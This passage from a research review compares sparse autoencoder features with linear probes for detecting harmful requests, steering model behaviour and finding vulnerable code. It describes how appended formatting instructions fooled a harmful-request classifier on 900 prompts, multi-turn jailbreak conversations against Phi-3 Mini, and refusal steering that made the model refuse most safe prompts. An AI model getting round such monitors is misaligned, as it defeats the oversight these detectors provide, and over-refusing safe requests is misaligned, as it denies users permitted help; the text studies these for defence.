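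Smith and colleagues had no access to Anthropic's data, so they couldn't show that the same thing happened there. In their own test, they found little benefit from max-pooling, probably because Gemma collects the relevant information at the end of the user's message.

The strongest evidence in favour of features comes from OpenAI. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) used a version of GPT-4o and 2,610 passages that experts had labelled for harassment, violence and other restricted content. It also tested wrong answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews. Max-pooled features outperformed probes on raw activations, which agrees with Anthropic's result on a larger and more capable model than Gemma.

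However, the researchers recommend features only when there is little computing power to spare for each output. When there is more, they prefer prompted probing, which puts the passage into a new prompt with a question, such as whether it contains violence, and then applies a linear probe to the model's activations. The question directs the model's processing towards the danger. This method needed fewer labelled examples and generalised well, but the model has to process every passage a second time.

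Training the SAE also takes a lot of data. Tillman and Mossing used 136 billion tokens of ordinary text and 7.7 billion from conversations, which is hard to justify for a single detector.

### Tests from 2026

More recent work supports the 2025 finding that simple probes detect harmful requests well, but it also reveals some of their weaknesses.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions in a 768-dimensional space. Every concept was a direction by design, as SAEs assume. Some concepts tended to occur together, and some could appear only when a more general one was present. The researchers scored each feature as a detector only for the concept it matched best, so concepts without a matching feature didn't lower the scores. The features still detected their concepts imperfectly, and the benchmark reproduced the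 weak results seen in real models. No SAE design solved it. Features therefore fall short even on concepts with exact definitions, so the vagueness of a concept like harmful intent is not the only problem.

Simple classifiers have continued to do well on real models. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) reports that linear probes can predict harmful intent before the model starts to answer, with AUCs above 0.9, including on held-out data. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) trained small classifiers on the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Their F1 was 99% on one benchmark of harmful content but only 83% and 84% on two others. A near-perfect score like Google DeepMind's may therefore depend as much on the test set as on the detector.

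Linear probes also seem to keep working after further training of the model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* trained probes on base models from four families and applied them to two later versions of each model, one tuned for chat and one trained to reason. The direction for harmful requests had rotated by up to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC stayed about the same.

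SAEs and linear probes may both struggle when familiar concepts appear in unfamiliar combinations. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives a toy example in which the training data contain concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, but never 1 with 3. Both methods failed on the missing pair. Sparse coding, a slower method that searches for the best combination of directions for each activation, recovered all three concepts. An attacker who puts a familiar danger in an unfamiliar setting creates this kind of new combination, but we don't yet know whether sparse coding would help in a large model.

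### What people can read in a detector

Unlike a linear probe, which gives a score without an explanation, a feature-based detector comes with a list of features. People can check whether each feature belongs on the list, and doing so has already exposed several mistakes.

In Anthropic's biological weapons data, one feature counted strongly towards "harmless" although it responded only to instructions about academic formatting, such as a word limit and italics. Harmless prompts in the synthetic data happened to contain these instructions more often. Bricken and colleagues wrote three endings with such instructions and attached each to 300 harmful prompts. The feature classifier labelled almost all of these 900 prompts harmless, and the attack also worked on the classifier that used raw activations. When the group searched the raw activations for weaknesses instead, they found endings such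 as "Thanks so much for your help!", which were far less effective.

Smith and colleagues found a similar accidental pattern in an early version of their data. A feature for question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts well, because only the harmless ones included questions. They removed such patterns before the main comparison, so the linear probe beat the SAE on data they had used the SAE to clean. Without that cleaning, the probe might have learned the same patterns and generalised less well.

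Simple methods can sometimes find these mistakes too. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, Kantamneni and colleagues found that the best feature responded to punctuation, because the AI text usually ended in a full stop and the human text often ended in a space. When they later ran an ordinary linear probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it also scored highest on punctuation. The SAE still has a practical advantage, because it can separate several clues that a probe combines into one score.

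People can also misread a feature because its label is misleading. One feature that picked out places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989 had the automatic label "names of researchers and scientific authors". Anyone removing features with irrelevant labels would have discarded it. Detectors that are easier to understand can also be less accurate. Anthropic's simplest detectors, decision trees based on a few yes-or-no questions about features, were easy to follow but less accurate than logistic regression. OpenAI's detectors worked best with about 1,000 features, more than a reviewer could sensibly check for each alarm.

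### Detection and discovery

Smith and colleagues gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority. They said they would keep SAEs as a tool, but thought the field had probably invested too much in them. They based the decision partly on other groups' disappointing results for steering and for removing dangerous knowledge, and on Apollo Research's finding that linear probes were better at detecting deception. The case against features is that linear probes, an older method that takes little compute, are better at detecting harmful intent, which is an important task.

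Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment tested the wrong thing, which was whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few concepts. He thought there had never been much reason to believe that, and that even a perfect SAE, with no missing or muddled features, might not produce better detectors than a linear probe. Neel Nanda of the Google DeepMind team replied that he would have accepted a score slightly below the probe's, but that a large gap suggests the SAE failed to find the right concepts.

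Nanda's reply is more relevant to a developer who wants to catch harmful requests, because that developer cares about the labels. Marks is still right that a good description of a model need not make the best classifier, and a feature might track the model's internal concept of harm, which differs slightly from the labellers' concept.

Every detector described here used labelled examples to choose features, to weight them, or both, as did Anthropic's search for the unsafe code feature. Defenders of SAEs also say that features need no labelled examples for each concept, but the only way to do without them is to trust a feature's name, which the results for single features suggest is risky.

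Marks has a narrower version of this argument that the experiments don't address. Sometimes no labels can distinguish between two explanations of a model's behaviour. For example, a model that tells people what it believes and one that tells them what they want to hear will give the same answers whenever the two agree. If people could recognise the features behind each behaviour, they might be able to tell them apart without labelled examples. Marks's team had used features to remove a gender bias from a classifier without any data labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words also worked well, and Marks accepts that this makes the demonstration less impressive. Another participant doubted that developers would often be unable to create the data they needed.

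The defenders' best argument is that SAEs can help researchers discover concepts they didn't know to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, point out that the negative results all concern concepts that researchers had chosen beforehand. A linear probe can be used to check whether a prompt is about violence, but not to find out what a set of failures has in common. An SAE provides a list of candidates. In one of their examples, features suggested which concepts in news headlines predicted how many people would click. Some of the group had worked on that study, so they are not neutral, but the distinction between detecting chosen concepts and discovering new ones fits the evidence from both sides. The formatting and question-mark features, which nobody had thought to label, were discoveries of this kind.

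SAEs should also be compared with strong baselines when they are used for discovery. Marks reports that searching the training data by meaning, without any SAE, did well in a game where teams had to work out a model's hidden objective. One of the Google DeepMind researchers added it was still unclear whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than methods that need no access to the model's activations.

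A developer can use both methods. To investigate a strange failure, they could use an SAE to find a suspicious concept, collect examples of it and then train a linear probe to detect it. They would need the SAE only during the investigation, and could run the probe on every output with almost no extra computation.

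## How far can a model's behaviour be changed by steering a feature?

A feature that detects a concept less accurately than a linear probe might still be a good way to change a model's behaviour. Anthropic's buffer overflow demonstration showed that steering can change the code a model writes, but a developer also needs to know how often steering works and what else it changes. Since late 2024, several groups have measured both, mostly on social bias, refusals and everyday topics rather than code.

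### Choosing a feature

Choosing a feature by its label can be unreliable, because most labels describe the text that activates a feature, not the text it produces. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 215 features of Gemma 2 2B with reliable descriptions of both, and found that the two descriptions differed for 70.7% of them. Often the difference was harmless. For example, a feature that responds to tourism promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai, which would suit someone who wants travel writing. But in 7% of cases they found no connection between the two descriptions. One such feature responds to the word "progress" and promotes British English words such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

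It is safer to test candidate features before choosing one to steer. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) looked for a feature that would make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft chat model, refuse harmful requests more often. They asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and recorded which features were active while it refused. Fewer than 100 were active on at least two tokens. They then amplified candidates on 250 test prompts and kept the one that raised refusals most consistently.

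### Clamping or adding

Clamping moves an activation along the feature's direction by the difference between the feature's chosen and current strengths. The alternative is to add the same multiple of the direction at every token, whatever the feature's current strength.

Clamping a feature to strengthen a concept can weaken it on the tokens where the text expresses it most. Clamping at 4, for example, adds 4 units of the feature's direction on a token where the feature was off, but removes 2 units where it was already at 6. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, used addition instead of clamping to avoid these reversals. They also don't arise when the clamp value is higher than any the feature reaches naturally, as in Anthropic's demonstrations.

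Clamping a feature to zero subtracts only its current strength, so it has no effect on a feature that is already inactive. If a model writes a vulnerable line while its vulnerability feature is off, perhaps because a narrower feature represents the flaw instead, clamping the vulnerability feature to zero won't change the line.

Subtracting a feature's direction, or clamping the feature to a negative value, changes the activation but may push it into a region the model never reaches by itself. Anthropic raised this concern about its own additive method and suggested instead multiplying the strength of features that are already active. That would keep the edit closer to normal activations, but it couldn't affect an inactive feature.

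### Layer and tokens

Arad and colleagues found high output scores mostly among features in the last third of the layers, but steering at earlier layers can work too. O'Brien and colleagues changed their model's refusals a great deal by steering after the sixth layer, which they chose because their SAE had a much lower training loss there. An early edit passes through more of the model's computation, so its effect on the output is harder to predict from the feature's direction alone.

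Steering can be applied to every token or only some. Anthropic applied it to both the user's question and the model's answer, so it may have changed how the model processed the question. The company suggested that steering only the answer might give more precise results.

### Too little and too much

Arad and colleagues steered a "hair" feature and got a coherent sentence only at a well-chosen strength. At low strength, steering had no noticeable effect, and at high strength the model repeated "hair" over and over.

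To see why, suppose that only "crowd" and "hair" are plausible next words, with scores of 6 and 2, and that each unit of steering adds 1 to the score of "hair". The model converts scores into probabilities with an exponential function, so the probability of "hair" depends on the gap between the two scores.

| Steering strength | Score of "hair" | Score of "crowd" | Probability of "hair" |
|---|---|---|---|
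| 0 | 2 | 6 | 2% |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 5% |
| 5 | 7 | 6 | 73% |
| 10 | 12 | 6 | 99.8% |

If the model always picks the likeliest word, a steering strength of 1 does not change the text. At a strength of 10, the model picks "hair" almost everywhere, even right after another "hair", because steering promotes the word equally strongly whether or not it fits.

Strong steering also weakens the rest of the activation. Transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer uses it. If an activation has length 10 and someone adds a vector of length 30 at right angles to it, the sum has a length of about 32. After rescaling, the original activation, which holds what the model has computed so far, is only about a third as large as it would be without steering. The model's output may then stray from the user's question, even if the steered feature is unrelated to it.

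A usable range often lies between these extremes, but there is no standard unit for steering strength. Some groups state it as a multiple of a feature's maximum and others as a raw SAE value, so a strength of 10 in one study can't be compared with a strength of 10 in another.

### Social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet

To find the usable range for Sonnet, Anthropic steered 29 features related to social bias and political views at strengths from −20 to 20. It measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and with questions about medical research. It measured bias with BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal stereotypes about groups such as women or older people, and with additional questions about abortion and immigration.

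Steering at strengths between −5 and 5 did little harm to the model's accuracy on MMLU, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range. The range was the same for all 29 features, which surprised the researchers. If strength was measured the same way as in the earlier demonstrations, the buffer overflow example, at 5 times the maximum, was at the edge of this range.

Within the range, steering had clear effects, though not always the expected ones. Raising a feature for "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased measured gender bias by 10%. It also increased age bias by 13%, although the feature doesn't necessarily respond to text about age. The company calls such results off-target effects.

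The political questions showed the same pattern. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, but it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%. A feature about immigration changed anti-immigration answers by only 3.9%.

The most promising results came from features for neutrality and for considering multiple perspectives, which tended to lower bias in all nine BBQ categories. Raising the "multiple perspectives" feature from 0 to 5 reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7% without lowering accuracy on BBQ. These two features stood out among 29, so some of their success may be luck, and testing them on other questions would give a better estimate. In preliminary experiments, Anthropic found that prompts changed the political answers about as precisely as features did.

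### Refusals in Phi-3 Mini

O'Brien and colleagues tested their refusal feature at strengths of 10 and 12 in raw SAE values. They used WildGuard, a collection of safe and unsafe prompts, many of them phrased as role play or hypothetical questions. They also had GPT-4o attack the model in conversations of up to ten turns that began innocently and moved towards a harmful request. They ran roughly 100 of these conversations for each of five harmful goals.

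| Measure | No steering | Clamped at 10 | Clamped at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe WildGuard prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Successful attacks in conversations | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| Correct answers to school mathematics problems | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Steering cut the success rate of attacks that asked for malware from 80% of conversations to about 41%. The feature came from a single prompt about a Molotov cocktail, so it evidently works for harms that have little in common with that prompt.

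The losses are as large as the gains. At the higher strength, accuracy on MMLU fell to 36%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. The researchers found no refusals. The model got more questions wrong, and on MMLU it chose answer C far more often than any other.

To test whether the drop in accuracy came from making the model more cautious, the group amplified a feature for Western philosophy instead. Accuracy fell at least as much, and one answer included the false claim that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The drop therefore seems to come from amplifying a feature this strongly, whatever the feature is about.

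False refusals would be a serious problem in everyday use. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are unsafe and the WildGuard rates apply. Clamping the feature at 10 would make the model refuse about 32 more unsafe requests but also about 3,400 more safe ones, or more than 100 safe requests for each extra unsafe one. The real ratio would probably be lower, since many of WildGuard's safe prompts resemble attacks and most ordinary requests don't.

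One remedy is to steer only when a classifier flags a prompt as possibly unsafe, leaving the model unchanged for ordinary prompts. This requires a good classifier, and a developer who has one could simply block the prompts it flags. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest steering for borderline prompts, where the classifier's confidence is low and blocking would be too drastic.

### AxBench

O'Brien and colleagues compared steering only with the unsteered model. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, ICML 2025) compared it with the other methods a developer might use. In this benchmark, a model must follow an ordinary instruction while working a given concept into its answer. The tests covered the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, at two layers of each, with 500 concepts per layer.

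The concepts were the automatic labels of SAE features, so every concept had a feature to steer with. The methods that learn from examples had 144 short texts per concept, half of which contained the concept. For each concept, the researchers generated answers at 14 steering strengths, using five instructions to choose the best strength and five others to test it.

A language model gave each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, which a low rating pulls down more than it would an ordinary average. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. Any rating of 0 makes the final score 0, so an answer that repeats the concept but ignores the instruction scores 0.

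The table shows average steering scores, along with how well each method detected the same concepts.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a single direction trained both to detect and to steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
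| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept in the examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Direction of a linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Steering with features worked less well than steering with the difference between two averages, and prompting worked more than five times as well as features. For every method with a strength setting, increasing the strength made the model worse at following instructions.

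The table also shows that a good detector can be a poor steering tool. Choosing features by how well they detected the concept greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. The linear probe was among the best detectors and near the bottom for steering. A probe only has to separate two groups of texts, and the direction that does this best may have little influence on what the model writes.

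The labels partly explain the features' poor result. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels often describe single words and miss more abstract concepts. If a label is wrong, the feature fails the test even if it steers the model perfectly towards something else. The group had an interest in the comparison because it invented ReFT-r1, but the much older methods of prompting and fine-tuning beat both ReFT-r1 and the features.

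### How much of the gap have later studies closed?

Features selected with Arad and colleagues' output-score filter scored about 0.55 and 0.47 in the two layers of Gemma 2 9B, compared with the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues had reported. In *AxBench*, LoRA scored about 0.6 and prompting about 1.07.

Much of that improvement did not come from the filter. Without it, Arad and colleagues already got scores of about 0.29 and 0.39 in the two layers, possibly because they had drawn different instructions or because the judging model is inconsistent. From those scores, the filter closed about a third of the gap to prompting in one layer and an eighth in the other. The averages with the filter include only the features that passed it, so a developer who needs a particular concept may find that the filter removed its feature.

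The filter did not help in a later test on a different model. Liu and colleagues applied it to 500 concepts in one layer of Gemma 2 2B and averaged the scores over stricter and looser versions of the filter. By their figures, it did about 6% worse than no filter. Their own method, in which a language model investigates what activates each feature and what the feature promotes, did 23% better than no filter. The unfiltered score was only 0.140, so the improved average is still only about 0.17. In the original benchmark, prompting scored 0.731 in that layer.

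Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got better results by replacing the labels. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for features whose activity matched a tag. They kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum and chose a separate steering strength for each. On several forums, steering Gemma 2 9B with these features worked about as well as the LoRA fine-tuning in the original benchmark.

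This supports the view that good features had been overlooked because their labels were bad. But prompting also improved with the simpler labels and still worked better than steering. The two researchers had also started from the features and kept the concepts that matched them, whereas a developer starts from a concept and needs to find a feature for it. They describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful in research than in production.

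Steering many features at once can also help. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* reports tests with sets of 100 to 1,500 features, chosen using examples of good and bad outputs. In Llama 2 7B, the best set raised the share of non-toxic continuations from 63% to 85%, while steering with a plain difference of means raised it to 68%. In Gemma 2 2B, the advantage was smaller (75% against 71%), and features had no advantage on another task, about conflicts between the prompt and the model's own knowledge.

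Features performed better in these results than in *AxBench*, although the comparison did not include prompting. Adding more features stopped helping after a point and sometimes made steering worse. Features also lose much of their appeal when hundreds are used together, because nobody can easily check what each one contributes.

Steering methods are difficult to compare because a method can seem to have few side effects when it is merely applied weakly. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) addresses this by adjusting the strengths until each method shifts the model's output probabilities by the same amount before comparing the results.

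### Predicting side effects

Testing every candidate feature for side effects takes a lot of computing, so Duan tried to predict the side effects before steering. He measured the effects of 300 features in each of four models, from the tiny Pythia-70M to Llama 3.1 8B, by adding one unit of each feature's direction to the last token of many short Wikipedia passages.

A feature is stable if steering it changes the scores of possible next tokens in a similar way in every passage. It has high collateral if steering it changes many other features in a later layer relative to how much it changes the output.

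Some side effects of steering are predictable because features overlap. If another feature's encoder weights have length one and an overlap of 0.3 with the steered direction, adding 10 units of that direction raises the other feature's reading by 3. A direction with many close neighbours should therefore disturb more features. Duan trained a simple regression on part of the data, using such geometric measures along with others, such as how often features are active together and how strongly a direction affects token scores.

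The predicted ranking of held-out features agreed moderately with the measured ranking. The rank correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from 0.40 to 0.59 for stability and from 0.38 to 0.63 for the number of other features disturbed. Gemma 2 2B had the lowest correlations on both measures.

A separate experiment tested whether the predictions help in choosing features. In Llama, the features predicted to be best caused 26% less collateral than those predicted to be worst, but they weren't significantly more stable. In Pythia, they were more stable but didn't cause clearly less collateral. GPT-2 was the only model in which they did better on both measures, and in Gemma the gain was small. The most useful warning sign also differed between models, so a developer would have to measure a few hundred features in each new model before predicting the rest.

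Changes in other features are also only an indirect measure of the side effects users would notice. For example, Duan did not test whether his low-collateral features do less harm to a model's mathematical ability. He also steered only at low strengths, and in GPT-2 the low-collateral features' advantage had already shrunk at twice the usual strength.

### Features compared with other ways to change behaviour

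| Method | Cost | Precision | How to undo it | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Little to set up, but extra tokens in every request | Best overall in *AxBench* | Delete the prompt | Users may be able to talk the model out of it |
| Fine-tuning | Examples and a training run for each behaviour | Second best | Remove the added weights or restore the old ones | Can change behaviour unrelated to the training data |
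| Difference of means | Examples and one subtraction | Well below fine-tuning | Stop adding the direction | Too much strength harms other abilities |
| SAE feature | A costly SAE that serves many concepts | Varies greatly between features | Stop the edit | Too much strength harms other abilities, and labels may not predict the effects |

Language models can now generate labelled examples very cheaply. Wu and colleagues spent less than $0.00006 on each one, so a set of 144 costs less than a cent. This weakens the claim that features save money because they need no labelled data. Features cost less to use if someone has already published an SAE for the model.

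Unlike fine-tuning, steering with a feature or a difference-of-means direction can be switched on for one conversation, or even one token, and a developer can adjust its strength without retraining. Prompts are almost as flexible, though, and work on closed models. Steering can also weaken a model's safeguards.

For most products, a developer should try a prompt first and fine-tuning next. If neither is suitable and the developer has examples of the behaviour, a difference of means is the simplest form of steering to test.

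Features make more sense when a developer steers a suspicious feature as an experiment to understand a behaviour. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that this guards against labels that reflect only a quirk of the dataset. It hardly matters that the steered model is worse at mathematics, because no customer will use it.

The best-known features to investigate in this way are the persona features that OpenAI found in models trained on insecure code.

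Steering could also serve as an emergency measure against a behaviour that prompting doesn't stop, while the developer prepares a permanent fix. The results from Phi-3 Mini make this plausible, since steering the refusal feature made attacks over several turns less successful. But O'Brien and colleagues didn't test whether a stronger prompt would have worked as well, and the developer would have to accept a less capable model until the fix was ready.

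## Can features find vulnerable code and make a model write safer code?

Most of the detection and steering results so far come from ordinary text. Code is easier to check because it can be tested. Since 2025, several groups have used SAE features, or directions found in other ways, to detect flawed code and make models write better code.

### Three ways to build a detector

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025) used published SAEs for two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B, and three collections of Java functions with a buggy and a repaired version of each. Defects4J supplied 488 real bugs and GitBug-Java another 90. The third has 162 bugs that its makers inserted into solutions to HumanEval, a set of programming tasks.

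For each feature, the group calculated the absolute difference in its strength between the two versions in each training pair, then averaged these differences across pairs. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, on the features with the largest averages. The pairs cover bugs in general, so a good score would not by itself show that the features respond to vulnerabilities.

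Shan, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, trained new SAEs for the purpose. Ordinary SAE training may ignore a faint difference between vulnerable and sound functions, so the group added the labels to the loss:

loss = reconstruction error + 0.5 × sparsity penalty + classification error

The last term is the error of a linear classifier that uses the features to predict whether the code is vulnerable, so training favours features that help it predict this. The group used four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained a separate SAE at each layer, on the activation at the last token of the code, and looked for the layer where the vulnerability signal was clearest. Two of their datasets, BigVul and PrimeVul, contain C and C++ functions. The third, PreciseBugs, contains longer files in many languages. Each dataset needed its own SAEs, so this approach loses a main convenience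 of SAEs, which is that one can serve many concepts.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) tried to predict a model's mistakes before it had written any code. They gave the base version of Gemma 2 2B short Python exercises from the MBPP dataset, each with three tests. The model passed all three tests on 29.9% of the exercises.

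Tahimic and Cheng read the Gemma Scope features at the last token of the prompt and discarded those that were often active on ordinary text. For each remaining feature, they compared its average strength on prompts that led to incorrect programs with its average on prompts that led to correct ones, and divided the difference by its uncertainty to get a t-statistic. They used the feature with the highest t-statistic across all 26 layers as the detector. Such a feature might show that an exercise is hard for the model, but it can't locate a faulty line because the model hasn't written any code yet.

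### What guessing would score

Melo and colleagues and Tahimic and Cheng both report F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) with recall (the share of flawed programs caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A detector that flags every program has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of programs that are flawed. If half are flawed, its F1 is 0.67. The table lists this score beside the reported ones.

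| Test | Share of flawed programs | F1 from flagging everything | Reported F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitBug-Java, Gemma 2B | 50% | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Defects4J, GPT-2 Small | 50% | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| HumanEval in Java, Gemma 2B | 50% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| MBPP, base Gemma 2 2B | 70% | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| MBPP, chat version of Gemma 2 2B | 62% | 0.76 | 0.77 |

Tahimic and Cheng describe their feature as a reliable error alarm, but its F1 is no better than they would get by flagging every exercise. Its precision and recall imply that it also flagged about 97% of the exercises that the model solved. Its AUC, which flagging everything doesn't improve, was only about 0.6. When they made the model's choice of words more random, F1 rose as high as 0.986. They interpret this as robustness, but it would also happen if the model failed nearly every exercise at that setting.

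The Java results are better. The features scored higher than three transformers that Melo and colleagues fine-tuned for the same task. However, a fifth of GitBug-Java is only about 36 functions, so one function changes the score by roughly three percentage points. The group also tried every layer and several numbers of features, and with so few functions, the best score will be partly due to luck.

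Shan and colleagues rely mainly on the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that guesses or flags everything. This suits their data, because only one function in 45 in the PrimeVul test set is vulnerable. These are their results with Llama 3.1 8B, together with those of Claude Opus 4.5:

| Detector | BigVul | PrimeVul | PreciseBugs |
|---|---|---|---|
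| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.27 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| Linear probe | 0.42 | 0.16 | −0.02 |
| SAE trained without labels | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| SAE trained with labels (SAGE) | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Features beat the linear probe here, unlike in most of the tests on harmful requests. On BigVul, with CodeLlama as the underlying model, SAGE and the probe both caught about 77% of the vulnerable functions, but 82% of the functions SAGE flagged were vulnerable, compared with 25% of those the probe flagged. Because both caught about the same share, a badly chosen threshold can't explain the gap.

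It is less clear that SAGE's lead comes from sparse features. Its encoder and classifier together form a small neural network trained on labels, which can learn patterns that a linear probe cannot. The fairest comparison would have been with an ordinary neural network of the same size, trained without the reconstruction and sparsity terms, but the group did not include one.

Every method did poorly on PreciseBugs. SAGE with Llama 3.1 flagged 70% of the vulnerable files but also about 55% of the non-vulnerable ones. A quarter of the files it flagged were vulnerable, compared with about a fifth if files were flagged at random.

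### The flaw or the habits of the dataset?

Like detectors of harmful requests, these detectors could have learned accidental differences between the two groups in their training data. Repairs often add lines, for example, so a classifier might learn that shorter functions are buggy. Wendlinger and colleagues, who used pairs of vulnerable and corrected Java programs for another purpose, found that the two versions differed in length by 159 characters on average.

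Melo and colleagues randomly split each collection into 80% for training and 20% for testing, but do not say whether they kept the two versions of a function together. If they didn't, the test set sometimes contained a near copy of a training function with the opposite label, which might have lowered the scores as easily as raised them. Functions from the same project could also appear in both sets, which could raise the scores if the classifier learned the project's style.

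Some evidence suggests that the Java detectors learned superficial patterns. When the group tested each detector on the other two collections, some scores fell noticeably. One of the two example features comes from the first layer of Gemma 2B, where an activation still depends mostly on the current token and its neighbours. The researchers warn that the features may reflect token statistics, and cite the finding by Heap and colleagues that SAEs trained on random networks can look just as interpretable. The group didn't train a probe on the raw activations, so the study doesn't show that the SAE added anything.

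Shan and colleagues were more careful about overlap between training and test data. For BigVul and PrimeVul, they removed every training function that was too similar to a test function, ignoring trivial differences. For PreciseBugs, they tested only on code from after January 2023. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5-Coder came out in 2024 and could have been pretrained on some of that code, but this evidently didn't help much.

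Near copies therefore can't explain the high scores on BigVul. The group attributes the lower scores on the other two datasets to attacks that the underlying models haven't learned. The BigVul scores could also be higher because its vulnerable functions share traits other than the vulnerability itself. Training a detector on BigVul and applying it unchanged to PrimeVul would test this, but the group trained a new detector for each dataset.

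The files in PreciseBugs were often too long for the models, so the researchers extracted 4,096 tokens around the known position of the flaw or its repair. The detectors performed close to chance even with this help, which a developer looking for a flaw wouldn't have.

Shan and colleagues attribute the difficulty to what they call signal submersion. In the later layers, the average vulnerable activation differs from the average safe one by less than 5% of the length of the overall average activation. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the overall average is the same for every input, so a classifier can subtract it.

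The group also used a better measure, which compares the gap between the two classes with the spread within each. It peaked in the intermediate layers and then fell, which is a good reason to avoid the last layer. With CodeLlama on PreciseBugs, SAGE raised this measure to 12.7 times its earlier peak, but the resulting detector had an MCC of only 0.11, so a higher value doesn't guarantee a useful detector.

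None of the three studies ran a static analyser on the same code, so they can't show whether features find flaws that existing tools miss.

### A direction for secure code

To correct code, researchers need a direction that changes what the model writes. Wendlinger and colleagues used their secure-code direction, which is the difference between the average activations for secure and vulnerable answers. Their concept vectors are therefore not SAE features. Each answer was the letter A or B, and A was the secure version in about half the pairs, so the effect of the letter cancelled out in the average.

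Fifty pairs gave almost the same direction as the full set of more than 400. Directions from Python, C++ and Java programs were also similar. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, ranged from 0.58 to 0.95 across five models, so the group used the Python direction for every language.

Security was much less closely related to correctness. In Llama 3.1 8B, the direction for secure code and a direction for working code had a similarity of 0.02. The similarity was higher in models specialised for code, up to 0.44. Steering towards security therefore doesn't automatically make a program work.

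The group also looked for separate representations of four types of vulnerability: running text from users as code, rebuilding objects from untrusted data, mishandling memory and failing to check input. They projected activations from vulnerable programs onto a plane and found that programs with the same type of flaw formed clusters. They report that the clusters emerge around layers 20 to 25 of Llama 3.1's 32 layers, but their simple classifier separated the four types best at layer 14, with an F1 of 0.72, and scored only 0.44 to 0.48 in layers 20 to 25.

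All the programs in this test were vulnerable, so the clusters may reflect what the code is about. Programs that mishandle memory contain memory functions, and a model could group them by the names of those functions without representing any flaw. The model would be distinguishing subjects if corrected versions of the programs fell into the same clusters, and flaws if they fell elsewhere.

### What steering did to security and to working code

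Wendlinger and colleagues added the secure-code direction at one layer, on every token of the prompt and answer. They tested six models on CodeGuard+, a benchmark of 91 prompts that covers 34 types of weakness. They used unit tests to check whether each program worked, and two static analysers, CodeQL and Sonar, to check whether it was secure.

The group compared steering with three alternatives: a comment in the prompt that emphasised security; SafeCoder, which fine-tunes a model on secure code; and constrained decoding, in which hand-written rules require or forbid certain words while the model writes. The table gives the percentage of programs that both worked and were secure.

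| Model | Unchanged | Steered | Security comment | SafeCoder | Constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 33.0 | 34.9 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.7 | 52.9 | 46.2 | not tested | 59.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 44.2 | 48.7 | not tested | 49.0 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 52.8 | 60.3 | not tested | not tested | 62.4 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 42.1 | 48.2 | not tested | 25.5 | not tested |
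| StarCoder2 7B | 45.5 | 46.4 | 13.7 | not tested | not tested |

(The paper also gives a lower figure for steered Mistral, but that row matches the results for unchanged CodeLlama, apparently by mistake.)

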